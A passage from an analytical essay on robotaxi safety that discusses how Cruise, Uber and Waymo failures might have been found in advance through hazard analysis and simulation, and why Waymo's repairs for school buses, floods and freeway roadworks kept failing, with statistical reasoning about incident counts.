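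Both sides can cite those three weeks as evidence. Cruise evidently had the data and simulator it needed to study this failure beforehand. But it studied the failure only after a woman had been badly hurt and its engineers knew what to search for, which is roughly what themafia predicted.

Little evidence suggests that Cruise had many harmless incidents resembling the dragging to learn from. In January 2025 NHTSA closed an investigation for which Cruise had identified 2,759 reports about avoiding pedestrians or about how its cars generally behaved after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one, and three of those caused injuries. The agency does not separate the reports from before and after October 2023. Cruise could have learned a lot from many near misses about how its cars approached pedestrians, but almost nothing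 about what they did with a pedestrian underneath. The useful precursors would have been collisions with cones or bollards in which the software misidentified which side of the car was hit, and an engineer might easily have filed those under minor damage.

### Asking what every command could do wrong

Some methods of hazard analysis are meant to make questions like "What if the location is wrong?" routine. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the Cruise crash, so STPA is the right kind of method for analyzing it.

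Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a pedestrian. Then they draw a diagram of what controls what, including the software, the brakes, the remote workers and the information that passes between them. They take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be dangerous if the controller did not give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it going for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each of those could come about. For the command to pull over after a collision, the middle step might produce something like this:

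| How the command goes wrong | Possible result |
| --- | --- |
| The car does not pull over | A lorry runs into it on a freeway |
| The car pulls over in the wrong circumstances | It drags a person trapped underneath |
| The car pulls over too early | It moves before a remote worker has looked at the video |
| The car goes on pulling over for too long | It pushes a barrier along the street |

The entry about a trapped person covers the Cruise crash even though it doesn't mention a Nissan. In the last step, analysts would then ask why the software might not detect the person, and one of the more obvious answers is that the car's own body blocks the view. Asking about the timing of Uber's braking command leads directly to the one-second delay.

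Such a table is easy to fill in when you already know about the crashes. A fairer test is whether analysts can find an accident they don't know about. Leveson describes one such test from the early 2010s, in which the Electric Power Research Institute had specialists in several methods analyze the same nuclear plant design. An accident had already happened with that design, but the analysts didn't know about it, and only those using STPA identified it. There is very little evidence of this kind, and this account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

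STPA has an advantage over a driving simulator because its diagram can include people. Bauranov writes that robotaxi passengers have repeatedly opened doors into oncoming traffic. A search that only varies how other cars drive will never find this failure, but an analyst whose diagram includes the passenger and the door should think of it fairly quickly.

However, STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these events is. If a car has 20 commands and the analysts consider four ways for each to go wrong in 200 kinds of situation, they have 16,000 entries. The most important entry may be among them but marked "extremely unlikely".

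### Replaying crashes and searching for new ones

Simulation can help with a long list because a computer can try many of the entries. One simple approach is to take crashes that human drivers have already had and simulate the automated driving system in the driver's place. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021) did this with reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. The crashes happened from 2008 to 2017 in and around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running its service.

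In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and no crash occurred. In another 39, it replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

These are good results for the software of the time, and no one else was hurt to get them. But replaying old crashes mainly tests whether a car avoids human mistakes. A sober human driver doesn't forget where a pedestrian was because she now looks more like a bicycle, so human crash records are unlikely to include a crash with that cause. A replay that ends at the moment of impact would also have missed what happened afterward in the Cruise crash, which is what made it notorious.

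Adaptive stress testing looks for crashes that have not happened yet. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance software, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). A second program plays against the driving software by choosing small disturbances at each step, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor measurement. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash. If their probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, it tries to make

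log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ

as large as possible while still causing a crash. The logarithms just turn a product of tiny probabilities into a sum. For example, a crash might require a pedestrian to stop suddenly, with a probability of one in 100, just as the sensors misplace her by half a metre, with a probability of one in 1,000. That combination has a probability of one in 100,000. The search would prefer it to a crash that needed ten such errors in a row, because the ten errors are practically impossible.

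Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tended to produce crashes the car couldn't have avoided, and to repeat the same kinds. One likely "failure" is a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, which teaches nobody anything. They found more varied and useful failures by building more knowledge about driving into the search, but people still had to tell the program what an interesting failure looks like.

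Ordinary simulated driving also wastes most of its time on uneventful miles. To address this, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023). They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that they did not obscure the dangerous ones.

A test full of dangerous drivers would exaggerate the crash rate, so Feng and colleagues corrected for it. If a driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000 on real roads but in one out of ten in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. They combined this simulated traffic with a real car on test tracks and reported that their method estimated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. At those rates, 2,000 to 200,000 test miles could provide as much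 information about crashes as 200 million ordinary miles.

This greatly eases the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described, but it speeds up only the discovery of crashes that the simulated traffic can cause. Making the other drivers much more aggressive would not reveal, for example, that a car will drive into a flooded underpass on an empty road.

### Crash reports and invented worlds

Newer work tries to widen the range of situations. Many driving models learn mostly from journeys on which nothing went wrong, so in *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) converted written crash reports into the same format as recordings of normal driving. This let a program look up similar scenes. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, to judge proposed actions as unsafe, safe, or reasonable, meaning both safe and what a sensible driver would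 probably do. They compared its judgements with labels people had given to 1,275 combinations of scene and action.

| What the model could consult | Reasonable actions it recognized | Unsafe actions it caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24% | 72% |
| Normal driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Normal driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

With the crash reports, the model became much better at accepting sensible driving and much worse at spotting danger. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that it treated the lack of a similar crash in the collection as evidence that an action was safe. They had used only part of NHTSA's reports and expect a larger collection to help. A version that also considered alternative actions classified unsafe actions as reasonable in 24% of cases instead of 36%.

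One shouldn't read too much into percentages from an old model, but people reviewing a design can make the same mistake. They can reason that a crash needn't worry them because nobody has ever reported one like it. That is a bad way to look for failures that haven't happened yet, and having a library of past crashes makes it tempting to reason this way.

Early in 2026 Waymo announced a "world model" based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating scenes that a user can move through. Waymo's version produces lidar readings as well as camera images, so engineers can describe an unusual situation, such as Waymo's examples of a tornado and an elephant, and see how the driving software responds. This could cover far more situations than adjusting the speed of a simulated pedestrian, and it may turn out to be the most useful of these methods. So far, though, Waymo hasn't shown how many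 dangerous failures it has found in these scenes and later confirmed on a track or a road.

Realism is a problem for all of these methods. Patrikar and colleagues doubt whether simulations that others have built from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim. A simulated flood could look convincing but have the wrong lidar reflections, so a car might stop for it and still drive into a real flood.

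### What a search will miss

A search can find only failures that its simulator can represent and its pass-fail test can detect. If Uber had tested its car the way Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, by giving the software Herzberg's true position and correct label throughout, it could not have learned how the software would respond when the label kept changing. Adding random errors to her position would not have helped much, because the errors that mattered were in the classification.

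Uber had the means to simulate the crash more realistically. It later recreated the scene with newer software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had designed the new version with this crash in mind, so it isn't surprising that it passed. But the company could have run much the same test a year earlier with any of the jaywalkers its operators had encountered.

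The pass-fail test causes subtler problems. If a simulation ends at the first contact, it records the Cruise crash as a collision at 18.6 miles an hour and never reaches the dragging. If it continues but checks only for further collisions, the pullover may look like a success, because the car leaves the traffic lane without hitting anybody else. To detect the dragging, whoever writes the test has to think of checking whether the person under the car has moved.

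Engineers can use broader checks, such as whether the forces on any person ever exceed a limit, or whether the car moves after a collision before it has located everyone nearby. These would catch failures that nobody had thought of individually, but they also produce more false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

### Foreseeing a school bus is not enough

Waymo has had to recall its robotaxis over how they handled stopped school buses, flooded roads and roadworks, all of which almost anyone would expect a robotaxi to encounter. These recalls are hard to explain if the main problem is a failure to imagine what the cars might meet.

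They don't show that finding failures in advance is hopeless, either. An analyst using STPA would consider how long a command should last, which would lead directly to the case of a car that stops for the bus and then leaves too soon, and a simulator can check for that. But every item on the short, obvious list turns into dozens of failure modes as detailed as this one, and the company has to choose which to test thoroughly.

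Safety reviews also have to be repeated. Waymo says a software release introduced its school bus failure, so even an excellent review in the spring of 2025 could have passed a car that became unsafe that autumn.

Because the list of possible failures is endless, it is better to design the car so that fewer of them are dangerous. Neither Uber nor Cruise needed to predict its crash in detail. Uber's car would have been much safer if its software had kept a record of where an object had been even when it could not classify the object. The Cruise car needed only to stay still after hitting something that might be a person. Rules like these protect against many failures, including some that nobody has described.

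More cautious responses have drawbacks, which is why the companies had chosen differently. A car that brakes for every doubtful object may get hit from behind, and one that waits after every bump blocks the street. But these drawbacks can be smaller than engineers fear. After its crash, Uber removed the braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at a maximum of 25 miles an hour instead of 45.

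### How one could find out

Themafia can fairly object that people can always explain afterwards how somebody could have known. In both of these crashes, engineers could have found the failure beforehand, but they didn't find it, or at least didn't correct it, until a car had hit someone. Two famous crashes can't tell us how often engineers catch failures with reviews and simulators, because a failure removed before release produces no crash and no official report.

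The most useful evidence would be lists of hazards that companies finalize before deployment. A company entering a new city or releasing a major software version would list the failure modes it had considered and the test it had used for each. It could publish the list or, if it worried about competitors, leave it sealed with an independent body. After a year, independent reviewers would compare the list with the failures that had occurred.

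For each failure, the reviewers would record whether it was missing from the list, listed without an adequate test, or listed with a test that the car had passed. A missing entry suggests poor hazard analysis, while a passed test suggests an unrealistic simulator. Entries would have to be specific enough to test. The reviewers should also report the length of the list, since predicting ten failures is less impressive with 16,000 entries than with 500.

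Existing safety self-assessments are far from detailed enough to find dangerous failures before they happen on the road. After the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing self-driving cars to submit these reports, which until then had been voluntary. Uber published its own in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. The guidance for the reports listed only 12 broad elements, with few specifics about how to meet them. Cruise could not have learned from a heading such as "behaviour after a crash" that its software could mistake which side of the car a pedestrian was on.

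Companies could also run blind trials without waiting a year. Someone could put a known fault, such as a tendency to discard an object's history, back into a copy of the current software and ask a team that doesn't know about it to use the simulator to find what is wrong. If the team found 18 of 20 such faults, that would be much better evidence that the simulator helps find faults than a video of a simulated elephant.

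Two teams working separately on the same software could estimate how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 30 and the other finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all failure modes, the total is 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some software failures are harder to find than others. Both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones, so the real number left would probably be higher than 12.

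## Whether a fix holds once the failure is known

In arguing for robot drivers, Krisoft assumes that the hard part is over once a company knows about a failure. Waymo's school bus problem is the best public test of this. The expected behaviour was clear, and outsiders counted the failures. By mid-November 2025 Waymo had found a cause and installed a correction on every affected car, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

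### A year of school buses

On 20 November, three days after the last cars got the update, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counts 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place.

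Those five passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the cars may still have had the old software. In the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo says it began installing the update on 5 November and didn't reach every car until 17 November. The last of the 12 citations Waymo links to the fault was on 14 November. The five passes do suggest that Waymo's assurance was premature, unless its letter referred to an earlier update.

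The later cases are harder to dismiss. By 1 December the district had issued its 20th citation of the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, describes a car that moved through an opposing lane on 19 December as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By late January Austin had 23 cases and Atlanta had nine, up from the six reported in December in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

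Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The recall brought no new software, because its remedy was the update every car already had. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes two failed attempts at a fix, apparently counting the November update and the December recall separately. On Waymo's account, they were one attempt.

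The best-documented case happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

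The Waymo car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, another human driver passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus without a collision. Two days later the district reported another Waymo car passing a bus, this time on a route for pupils with special needs.

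The NTSB opened an investigation later that month. It could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the NTSB may not publish a probable cause before early 2027.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened its recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a small news blog, points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

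### Better is not the same as fixed

Waymo says it has seen "material improvement" since the November update. That could be true even though most of the incidents came afterwards, because the cars drove far more miles after the update. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, or 18 million miles over that period. By early 2026 it was driving four million a week, so it probably drove more than 100 million miles in term time during the following year. Even if the rate of illegal passes per mile had fallen to a fifth of what it was, more than half of them would still have happened after the update.

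This calculation favors Waymo, because NHTSA may have stopped counting long before November 2026. If the count covers only the first winter, the improvement must have been much smaller.

Austin's figures are more direct. The district recorded 19 passes in about 13 weeks up to 20 November, then four or five more by late January. The second period had about six weeks of school, allowing for holidays, and the old rate would have produced nine passes in that time. If the rate had not changed, a drop at least that large would occur by chance 5% to 12% of the time. The update probably helped, but it did not eliminate the failure.

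The Straits Times reports that Waymo now says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is much better evidence, because Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school between the start of April and early November, and at the old rate its district would have issued about 30 citations in that time. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation suggests a rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate.

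Waymo starts its count just after the last citation. The time since then is still fair evidence about the citation rate if citations arrive at random and the company didn't choose when to look. Here, a regulator's announcement prompted the statement.

The bigger problem is that the number of citations can differ from the number of passes. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which had documented 19 violations, and nobody has explained the difference. If the trouble did end in March, something other than the November update must have ended it, perhaps later software or a change in how remote workers answer.

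### The cause that Waymo gave

Koopman says the videos do not match Waymo's explanation that a waiting car sometimes moved to avoid blocking the bus. In many of them, the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. At least one car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Cars that did stop and set off again generally did not reposition to clear the bus's path. Koopman adds that they had no need to clear a path yet, because the bus would not leave until it had closed its door and turned off its signals.

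Peña said that a software issue "contributed to" the incidents, and Waymo never claimed that it explained every pass. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than half of the 25 passes that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by 20 November. The other 13 may have had another cause, but we can't conclude that they did, because some passes produced no citation. The update also included "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses, which suggests that Waymo's engineers were working on more than one problem.

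The dates raise another doubt. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with its August release, but Atlanta's schools have counted their cases from May. If even one of those happened before the release, it had a different cause. (May may simply be when the district started counting.)

Waymo's next step also suggests a second problem, that its cars may not have reliably recognized school bus signals. After the update, Waymo worked with the Austin district to collect data on the buses' light patterns in various conditions. It would have had little need for this data if its cars recognized the signals reliably and only misjudged who was in whose way. On 12 January, the car had a clear view in daylight and still had to request help determining whether the signals were active.

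So Koopman and Waymo could both be right, because different faults can look the same to a bystander. The November update may have completely fixed the fault that Waymo described, while cars kept passing buses because they misread the signals or got a wrong answer.

### The flooded road

Waymo had less time to learn from the floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Since it had already detected the hazard, better detection was not the main fix needed.

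Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone faster roads the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. But in May it had to pause service altogether in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Those streets may have had lower speed limits, in which case the April restriction was not designed to cover them. Even so, the company knew its cars could drive into floods and did not manage to keep them out of the water. A restriction based on weather and maps depends on somebody predicting where the water will be.

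NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report. Transport Topics quotes Waymo as saying it was working on additional software safeguards. Waymo does not seem to have published a final remedy since.

### The closed freeway lanes

The clearest case of a failure that came back is the one at freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted the cars and installed new software on all of them, then had to start again.

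The 13 incidents behind the June recall of 3,871 vehicles happened on three days. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the company then restricted freeway driving until it had added measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

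The April measures seem to have dealt with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance. They could not help a car that reached a line of cones and drove through a gap in it. Waymo says its software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day, and this time developed a fuller remedy. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. It installed the software on every driverless car between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In late July, Holt (2026) reported on the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

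By November, Waymo's cars were again entering closed freeway lanes, with eleven having done so since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of them drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day Waymo changed where its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer closures, but three days later three more drove into coned-off lanes. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

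California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its reasons included a car's attempt on 6 November to get past police vehicles holding back traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else the same day as the ban. On 19 November it filed a new recall of about 4,500 vehicles but was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

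Incident counts were similar before and after the June software, with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown, and we don't know how many freeway miles the cars drove in either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Waymo also describes the new recall as involving "unusual circumstances", so the autumn incidents may have a different cause from the spring ones, though they could endanger road workers either way.

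Koopman complained in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, that Waymo used quick fixes for buses, floods and roadworks, kept driving, and then had more incidents each time. The later November recall makes the complaint look stronger. Koopman also says that all three recalls came only after high-profile news stories, despite several earlier incidents over weeks or months. Waymo's account of the flood recall doesn't fit this, since the company decided on the recall four days after the San Antonio incident and lists no earlier incident.

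### How a failure survives its repair

The simplest explanation is that one symptom had several causes. If 60% of illegal passes happened because the software classified the car as being in the way, 30% because it misread signals, and 10% because remote workers gave wrong answers (these shares are invented), then completely fixing the biggest cause would still leave 40% of the passes. It would be reasonable for the school district to call that a failure, though engineers might just as reasonably call it a success.

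Engineers can also repair the wrong thing. If the timer on the supermarket door is at fault but a technician replaces the sensor, he may test the door by walking through quickly and conclude that it is fixed. A software change can likewise make a recorded incident come out right for a reason unrelated to the original error. For example, if the car now waits one second longer before deciding whether to move, the bus in that recording may happen to finish in time.

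Engineers can test a diagnosis fairly well by undoing only the suspected change in the faulty release and replaying every known incident. The diagnosis is probably right if all the illegal passes disappear, but if half of them remain, there is another cause to look for. Waymo could have run this test on its August change to how the software predicts what others will do, but its recall report does not say whether it did.

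Fixing one failure in learned software can make it perform worse in other situations. If a model predicts badly beside stopped buses, engineers can retrain it with more examples of them, but training adjusts weights that the model also uses for delivery vans, fire engines and everything else.

An update can make software fail on a case that the old version got right, which researchers who study updated models call a "negative flip". Suppose the old software handles 990 out of 1,000 recorded bus encounters correctly and the new software handles 996. The update might have fixed nine of the ten old failures and introduced three new ones. The overall score still improves, so engineers will find the new failures only if they compare the two versions case by case.

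Regression tests may not help much with negative flips, because engineers usually build the tests from past failures, and negative flips occur in situations the earlier software handled correctly. Nobody has a particular reason to save a recording of a car waiting properly behind a bus. Waymo's account of its August release fits this pattern.

Engineers can protect against this by keeping a large sample of ordinary successes as well as every failure. They must then work out which changes matter, since a new version will behave slightly differently in thousands of harmless ways.

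Some repairs also cause the opposite error. If the June software had given construction zones too much priority, the cars might have braked hard for a few cones left on the hard shoulder. An engineer who worries about that will choose a more moderate setting, and some cars will still drive between the cones.

### The people who answer questions

On 12 January the car stopped where it should have and requested help. The worker answered "No", which led the car to drive past the bus. The November fix would have made no difference, because it addressed cars that set off without human input.

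Mistakes by remote workers can therefore set a minimum failure rate. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, the cars send workers a question about one bus in 50, and workers wrongly answer "No" to one question in 100. That would cause an average of one illegal pass a week, even if the driving software never made a mistake. These figures are invented, but a company could easily measure its own.

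If a worker wrongly answers "No" when asked whether a bus's signals are active, the car may drive past a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait half a minute longer than it needs to. The software could therefore accept any "Yes" immediately but require a second worker to confirm a "No". If each worker is wrong once in 100 times, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both workers would be looking at the same video, with the same glare on it.

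As part of its fix for the freeways, Waymo gave remote workers more ability to help. That is sensible when a car is already in a construction zone. But a company that answers every software failure by adding a human check should also test that check, including how well the workers perform at the end of a long shift.

### Is end-to-end learning to blame?

Koopman speculates that the school bus trouble appeared because Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning. He had predicted that such systems would be better at ordinary driving but hard to control when engineers tried to correct rare mistakes. In June he asked whether the same change explained why Waymo's quick fixes kept failing.

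He offers this only as a conjecture. The timing and the difficulty of the repairs are consistent with it. But Waymo describes its system as having separate stages, and its head of onboard software has criticized rivals for relying on a single model. According to the recall report, the cause was a change in how the software predicted the behaviour of others. Such a change could cause the same problem in a system with many separate parts.

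A single learned component can produce negative flips, so the failed fixes are weak evidence that the entire system is end-to-end. Engineers at Waymo could test the conjecture by checking whether recent repairs hold less often than repairs from a few years ago. Outsiders mostly can't make that comparison, because the repairs that held didn't make the news.

### How many clean encounters prove a fix

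The rule of three gives a rough answer. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a single illegal pass. (The exact number is 2,995.) If there are any failures during the test, it needs more:

| Illegal passes during the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 |
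| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The company has to choose the length of the test in advance. If it keeps extending a failed test until the result passes, it can no longer claim 95% confidence. A test that allows no failures can also reject a repair that beats the target. If the true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the target, the chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure is only about 22%.

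Peña says Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, the fleet could pass this test in a week. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean three illegal passes a week, so the target is far too lenient for a fleet of that size.

A better target might be fewer than one illegal pass a month across the whole fleet. Proving that would take three months without an illegal pass, however many buses the cars meet, because a larger fleet meets more buses each month but also has to be proportionately more reliable at each one. Showing fewer than one a year would take three years without one, and Waymo updates its software much more often than that.

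The target should also be compared with Waymo's initial failure rate. Koopman puts its Austin fleet at 200 cars, about a fifteenth of the 3,067 in the recall. If Waymo's cars encountered 3,000 school buses a week nationwide, Austin's proportionate share was about 200, and its 1.5 illegal passes a week amounted to roughly one bus in 130. If they encountered 9,000 nationwide, the rate was about one in 390. These are very rough estimates, but they suggest that the cars could have become several times better, met a target of one in 1,000 and still illegally passed several buses a week nationwide.

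It also matters what counts as an encounter, which Peña's statement does not define. Driving past a bus whose signals are off does not test the car, and waiting behind five other cars is an easy test. A useful test of the repair Waymo described would be an encounter in which the software might classify the car as being in the way. If one encounter in 50 is like that, 3,000 encounters include only 60 useful tests, and 60 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate in those situations is below 5%.

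The encounters also have to be independent. The seven cars that drove between the cones on 18 May are closer to one failure than to seven, because they had the same software and probably met much the same arrangement of cones. Likewise, if a car waits correctly at the same bus stop every morning for a year, that is strong evidence about that stop but weak evidence about East Oltorf Street.

Engineers can speed this up by replaying recorded bus encounters in simulation. Stopped buses suit this method better than most situations because the correct response is to stay still, and very little else in the scene depends on what the car does. So it is puzzling that the August release passed Waymo's tests. The company may not have replayed enough buses, or the replays may not have reproduced whatever caused its software to classify the car as being in the way.

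### Comparing Waymo with Austin's drivers

Koopman thinks that human drivers are "more trainable" than Waymo's cars, based on a statement from an assistant chief of the school district's police. The assistant chief said the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses. About 98% of the people who got one in the first semester did not get a second, while Waymo got 24.

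We would expect close to 98% of ticketed drivers to get no second ticket even if tickets had no effect, so the figure doesn't prove that tickets work. Koopman estimates that about 1% of the cars in the area got a ticket that semester. If every driver had the same 1% chance, someone ticketed halfway through the semester would have about a 0.5% chance of another ticket before it ended, and about 99.5% of ticketed drivers would get no second one. The real figure is a little lower, presumably because some people drive past school buses more often than others, or care less about them.

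By the same measure, Waymo's cars would seem to learn from their violations even if they had learned nothing. If 24 violations were spread at random across 200 cars, about 23 cars would have at least one, and about 94% of those would have only one. To find out whether tickets change behaviour, the district would have to compare ticketed drivers with similar drivers who passed a bus without getting a ticket.

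Koopman's underlying point is still fair. All the Waymo cars run the same software, so it makes more sense to treat them as one driver with 24 violations than as 200 drivers. If the company wants credit for fixing every car with one update, it also has to accept blame for the whole fleet when an update fails.

His comparison of violations per car is less fair, because robotaxis drive much more than private cars. Twenty-four violations among 200 cars is 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. When NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation, it estimated that 2,000 Waymo cars were covering about two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. A private car that does 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 miles a week. If Austin's robotaxis were typical, they drove more than four times as far as private cars, so twelve times as many violations per car would be about three times as many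 per mile.

Waymo could argue that its cars illegally pass school buses only slightly more than half as often per mile as human drivers do. Blad cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Over three trillion miles, that is one illegal pass every 71,000 miles. Waymo's cars in Austin made 1.5 illegal passes a week over perhaps 200,000 miles, or one every 133,000 miles.

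But the national estimate comes from surveys, while the Austin count includes only the cases the district documented. If those are a small part of the real total, comparing the two makes Waymo look safer than it is. The comparison within Austin is better because the same bus cameras recorded both Waymo's cars and human drivers, and in that comparison Waymo did worse.

Illegal passes are better measured per stopped bus than per mile. A robotaxi that works through the night covers many miles when no school buses are on the road, while commuters drive when children are being picked up. Waymo says it is "confident" that its cars are better than human drivers around school buses, and it must have a good idea of how many stopped buses they meet. It could publish that number along with the number of illegal passes.

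### What miles on older software are worth

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, the month before the software release that Waymo blames for the school bus fault. If Waymo is right about when the fault began, it could not have appeared in any of those miles. Koopman argues that the company's miles are questionable evidence about its current software because most were driven on other versions, and that the school bus failures prove this.

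He is right about any particular failure. A car's perfect record with buses in June is little evidence of how it will handle them in September if the software has changed in between. But the old miles may still be evidence about crashes overall, because most of the software stays the same from one version to the next, as do most of the people who write and check it. If ten versions in a row have had few crashes, it is reasonable to expect few from the eleventh. Even the faulty August release's behaviour around buses caused no collisions.

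No Waymo release stays in use long enough for the company to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, which would take 275 million miles. The August release was in wide use for about two months. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars drive about 35 million miles in that time, an eighth of what is needed. To make any claim about deaths, Waymo therefore has to rely on miles driven by earlier releases and assume that what was true of them is still true.

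Old miles also keep some of their value as recordings, which go out of date more slowly than the results do, so Waymo can test its 2026 software on recordings of the buses its cars met in 2024. This works best if the sensors have not changed much and someone has kept the uneventful recordings along with the dramatic ones.

One could also use the record to estimate how often an update breaks something that used to work. Waymo's real numbers are not public, but suppose a company has released 40 versions and one of them made the cars noticeably worse at a familiar task. The best estimate of the rate is then 2.5%, but with so few releases the true rate could be as high as 11%. More releases would narrow that range if the company checked each one for abilities the cars had lost, but driving another 100 million miles on the current version would not.

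## Whether harmless incidents are noticed, and whether they predict injuries

Much of what the public knows about Waymo's school bus failures in Austin comes from cameras on the school district's buses. The buses carry them to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, and they also filmed robotaxis ignoring it. Without these cameras, there would have been very little evidence when a robotaxi drove past a bus and hit nobody.

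jefftk argues that a company can learn from mistakes that hurt no one. For that to work, someone has to notice those mistakes, and the mistakes have to resemble the ones that injure people.

### Failures that make no noise

A driverless car's collisions are hard to miss, because its motion sensors register the jolt and its bumper is usually damaged. Hard braking also shows up clearly in the log, and a car that blocks a junction soon prompts angry phone calls. An illegal pass of a school bus may leave none of these signs. On 12 January, the Waymo car on East Oltorf Street stopped, sent its query, received an answer and drove on, and the log of a drive without a violation could look much the same.

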